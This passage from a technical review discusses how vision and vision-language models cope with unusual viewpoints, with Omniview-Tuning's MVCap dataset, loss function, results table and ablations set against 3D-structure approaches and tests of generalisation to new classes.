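Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) say in *Omniview-Tuning* that training a ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects takes around 400 hours on a graphics card. They set out to do something similar for vision-language models with less computation. They gathered MVCap, a collection of 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects in 1,600 categories. Just over half the pictures are random views of 24,495 3D models, again from the upper hemisphere. The rest are frames from videos of real objects.

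An existing vision-language model, InstructBLIP, wrote the captions. At first it misidentified objects seen from odd angles. For example, it described one couch as a bed. Ruan and colleagues solved this by including the correct category in each request.

The training loss has two parts. Apart from a margin term, it is

L = L_match + λ Σ d(z, c).

The first part, L_match, is the usual loss for such models, which makes a picture's features similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. In the second part, z is the list of features for one view of an object, c is a weighted average of these features over all the object's views, and d is the distance between z and c. The sum includes only the five views of each object that lie farthest from c, so training mostly moves these views towards the rest. Training changes only a small part of the model, 6.6 million of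 about 150 million parameters in the two smaller versions of OpenCLIP, and mixes ImageNet's training photographs into the data.

The table gives results for a medium-sized and a large OpenCLIP model, and for a large MetaCLIP model, which is similar but starts with a better score. OOD-CV (Pose) consists of real photographs of objects in unusual poses.

| Test | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
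|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 44.2% → 61.7% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V | 58.1% → 65.4% | 65.7% → 72.2% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| OOD-CV (Pose) | 48.5% → 56.9% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| MIRO | 34.6% → 42.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% → 69.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9% → 57.0% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because MVCap includes IM3D, the source of the objects in ImageNet-V+. On the other three viewpoint tests, both OpenCLIP models improved by 5 to 8 points. MetaCLIP gained 2 points on ImageNet-V but got slightly worse on OOD-CV (Pose) and MIRO. A model that already handles viewpoint fairly well may gain little from this training.

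The training also lowered OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on some other pictures, by 8 points on CIFAR-100's small photographs and 8 points on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs rose by about 2 points, as expected after training on ImageNet.

Ruan and colleagues also tested what each part of the method contributes. Training the large OpenCLIP model on the same data with L_match alone raised its average on the four viewpoint tests from 53.4% to 56.0%. Adding a layer that transforms the features raised it to 57.5%, and adding the second part of the loss raised it to 62.3%. Training on millions of new views with L_match alone therefore produced less than a third of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from the second part of the loss, which uses information about which pictures show the same object. A larger collection of separate photographs would not provide that information.

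Choosing the most deviant views made little difference in Omniview-Tuning. With this choice, the smallest OpenCLIP model averaged 52.6% on the viewpoint tests. It averaged 51.5% when the views to be pulled in were random and 51.9% when the target was also random. In VIAT, searching for views worked much better than using random ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Omniview-Tuning picks from a fixed set of views and doesn't search for worse ones, and its tests use fixed pictures. It also has about 100 times as many objects as VIAT, which may make up for a less careful choice of views.

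### Adding views or building in 3D structure

Alcorn and colleagues suggested another remedy, giving networks information about 3D shape. A network that represented a bus as a solid object could in principle infer how it looks from a new side without training on images of that side.

An early comparison of the two approaches supports this idea, though for a different task. *Novel Object Viewpoint Estimation through Reconstruction Alignment* (2020) studies how to estimate the camera's movement between two pictures of an unfamiliar object. A method that reconstructs the object's 3D shape and aligns the two views generalised to new objects better than networks that predict the movement directly. But this task is about geometry, and a program can name an object without knowing the camera's position.

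Robotics researchers face the same choice with models that control robots from camera images. According to *AnyCamVLA*, these models struggle with new camera positions because they rely on flat colour images, with no information about where the camera is. *InfiNoVA* (2026) reports that adding point clouds, other 3D features or the camera's position improves performance from new viewpoints, but often requires a different architecture, extra inputs or a calibrated camera. *InfiNoVA* instead changes the training data, adding rendered views to existing recordings of robots at work. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) explores a third option, correcting the shift that a new viewpoint causes in the image features, without new recordings or a new architecture.

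Training on varied views can also help with views just outside the training range. In *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025), a simulated robot follows written directions through buildings it has not seen before. With its camera moved by 0.5 metres and 30 degrees, it succeeded 36.3% of the time. Training with changes of up to 0.4 metres and 20 degrees raised this to 47.5%, close to the 50.2% it reached when the training range included the test position. However, the test view was only 10 degrees outside the narrower training range, and an overturned bus is much further from an upright one.

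Prompting a model to reason step by step does not seem to be a substitute for training. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can judge how far a task has progressed when the pictures come from different viewpoints. Such prompting modestly helped only the stronger models, while explicit training made models robust.

None of these experiments compares two image classifiers trained on the same objects and views, with 3D structure built into only one. They suggest that both approaches can work, and that extra views are usually easier to add to an existing model. The effect of Omniview-Tuning's second loss term also shows that a network can gain a good deal from information about which views belong together, without any explicit 3D shape, so these two approaches aren't the only options.

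### New objects and new classes

All of VIAT's held-out objects belong to classes it trained on. If a network has seen nine sofas from odd angles and recognises a tenth, it has learned how sofas look from those angles. It may have learned this separately for each of the 100 classes, without learning anything general about how objects look when the camera moves.

That could be good enough for a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Nine objects for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would come to 9,000 3D models, fewer than MVCap already contains. But the models would have to match ImageNet's classes, and the renders would have to include views from below.

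Leaving some classes out of the viewpoint training would test whether its benefits extend to other classes. A network could train on unusual views of 80 classes and only usual views of the other 20, including some renders so that the image style is familiar. If it then did better on unusual views of those 20 classes than a network trained only on usual views, it would have learned something that carries over between classes. VIAT would need changes for this test because it shares misleading viewpoints only within a class.

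Cooper and colleagues' design includes a small version of such a test, with airplanes in every orientation and unfamiliar block figures in only a few. Unless networks generalise better across categories than theirs did within a single category, developers would need pictures of the underside of every kind of object they want a network to recognise from below.
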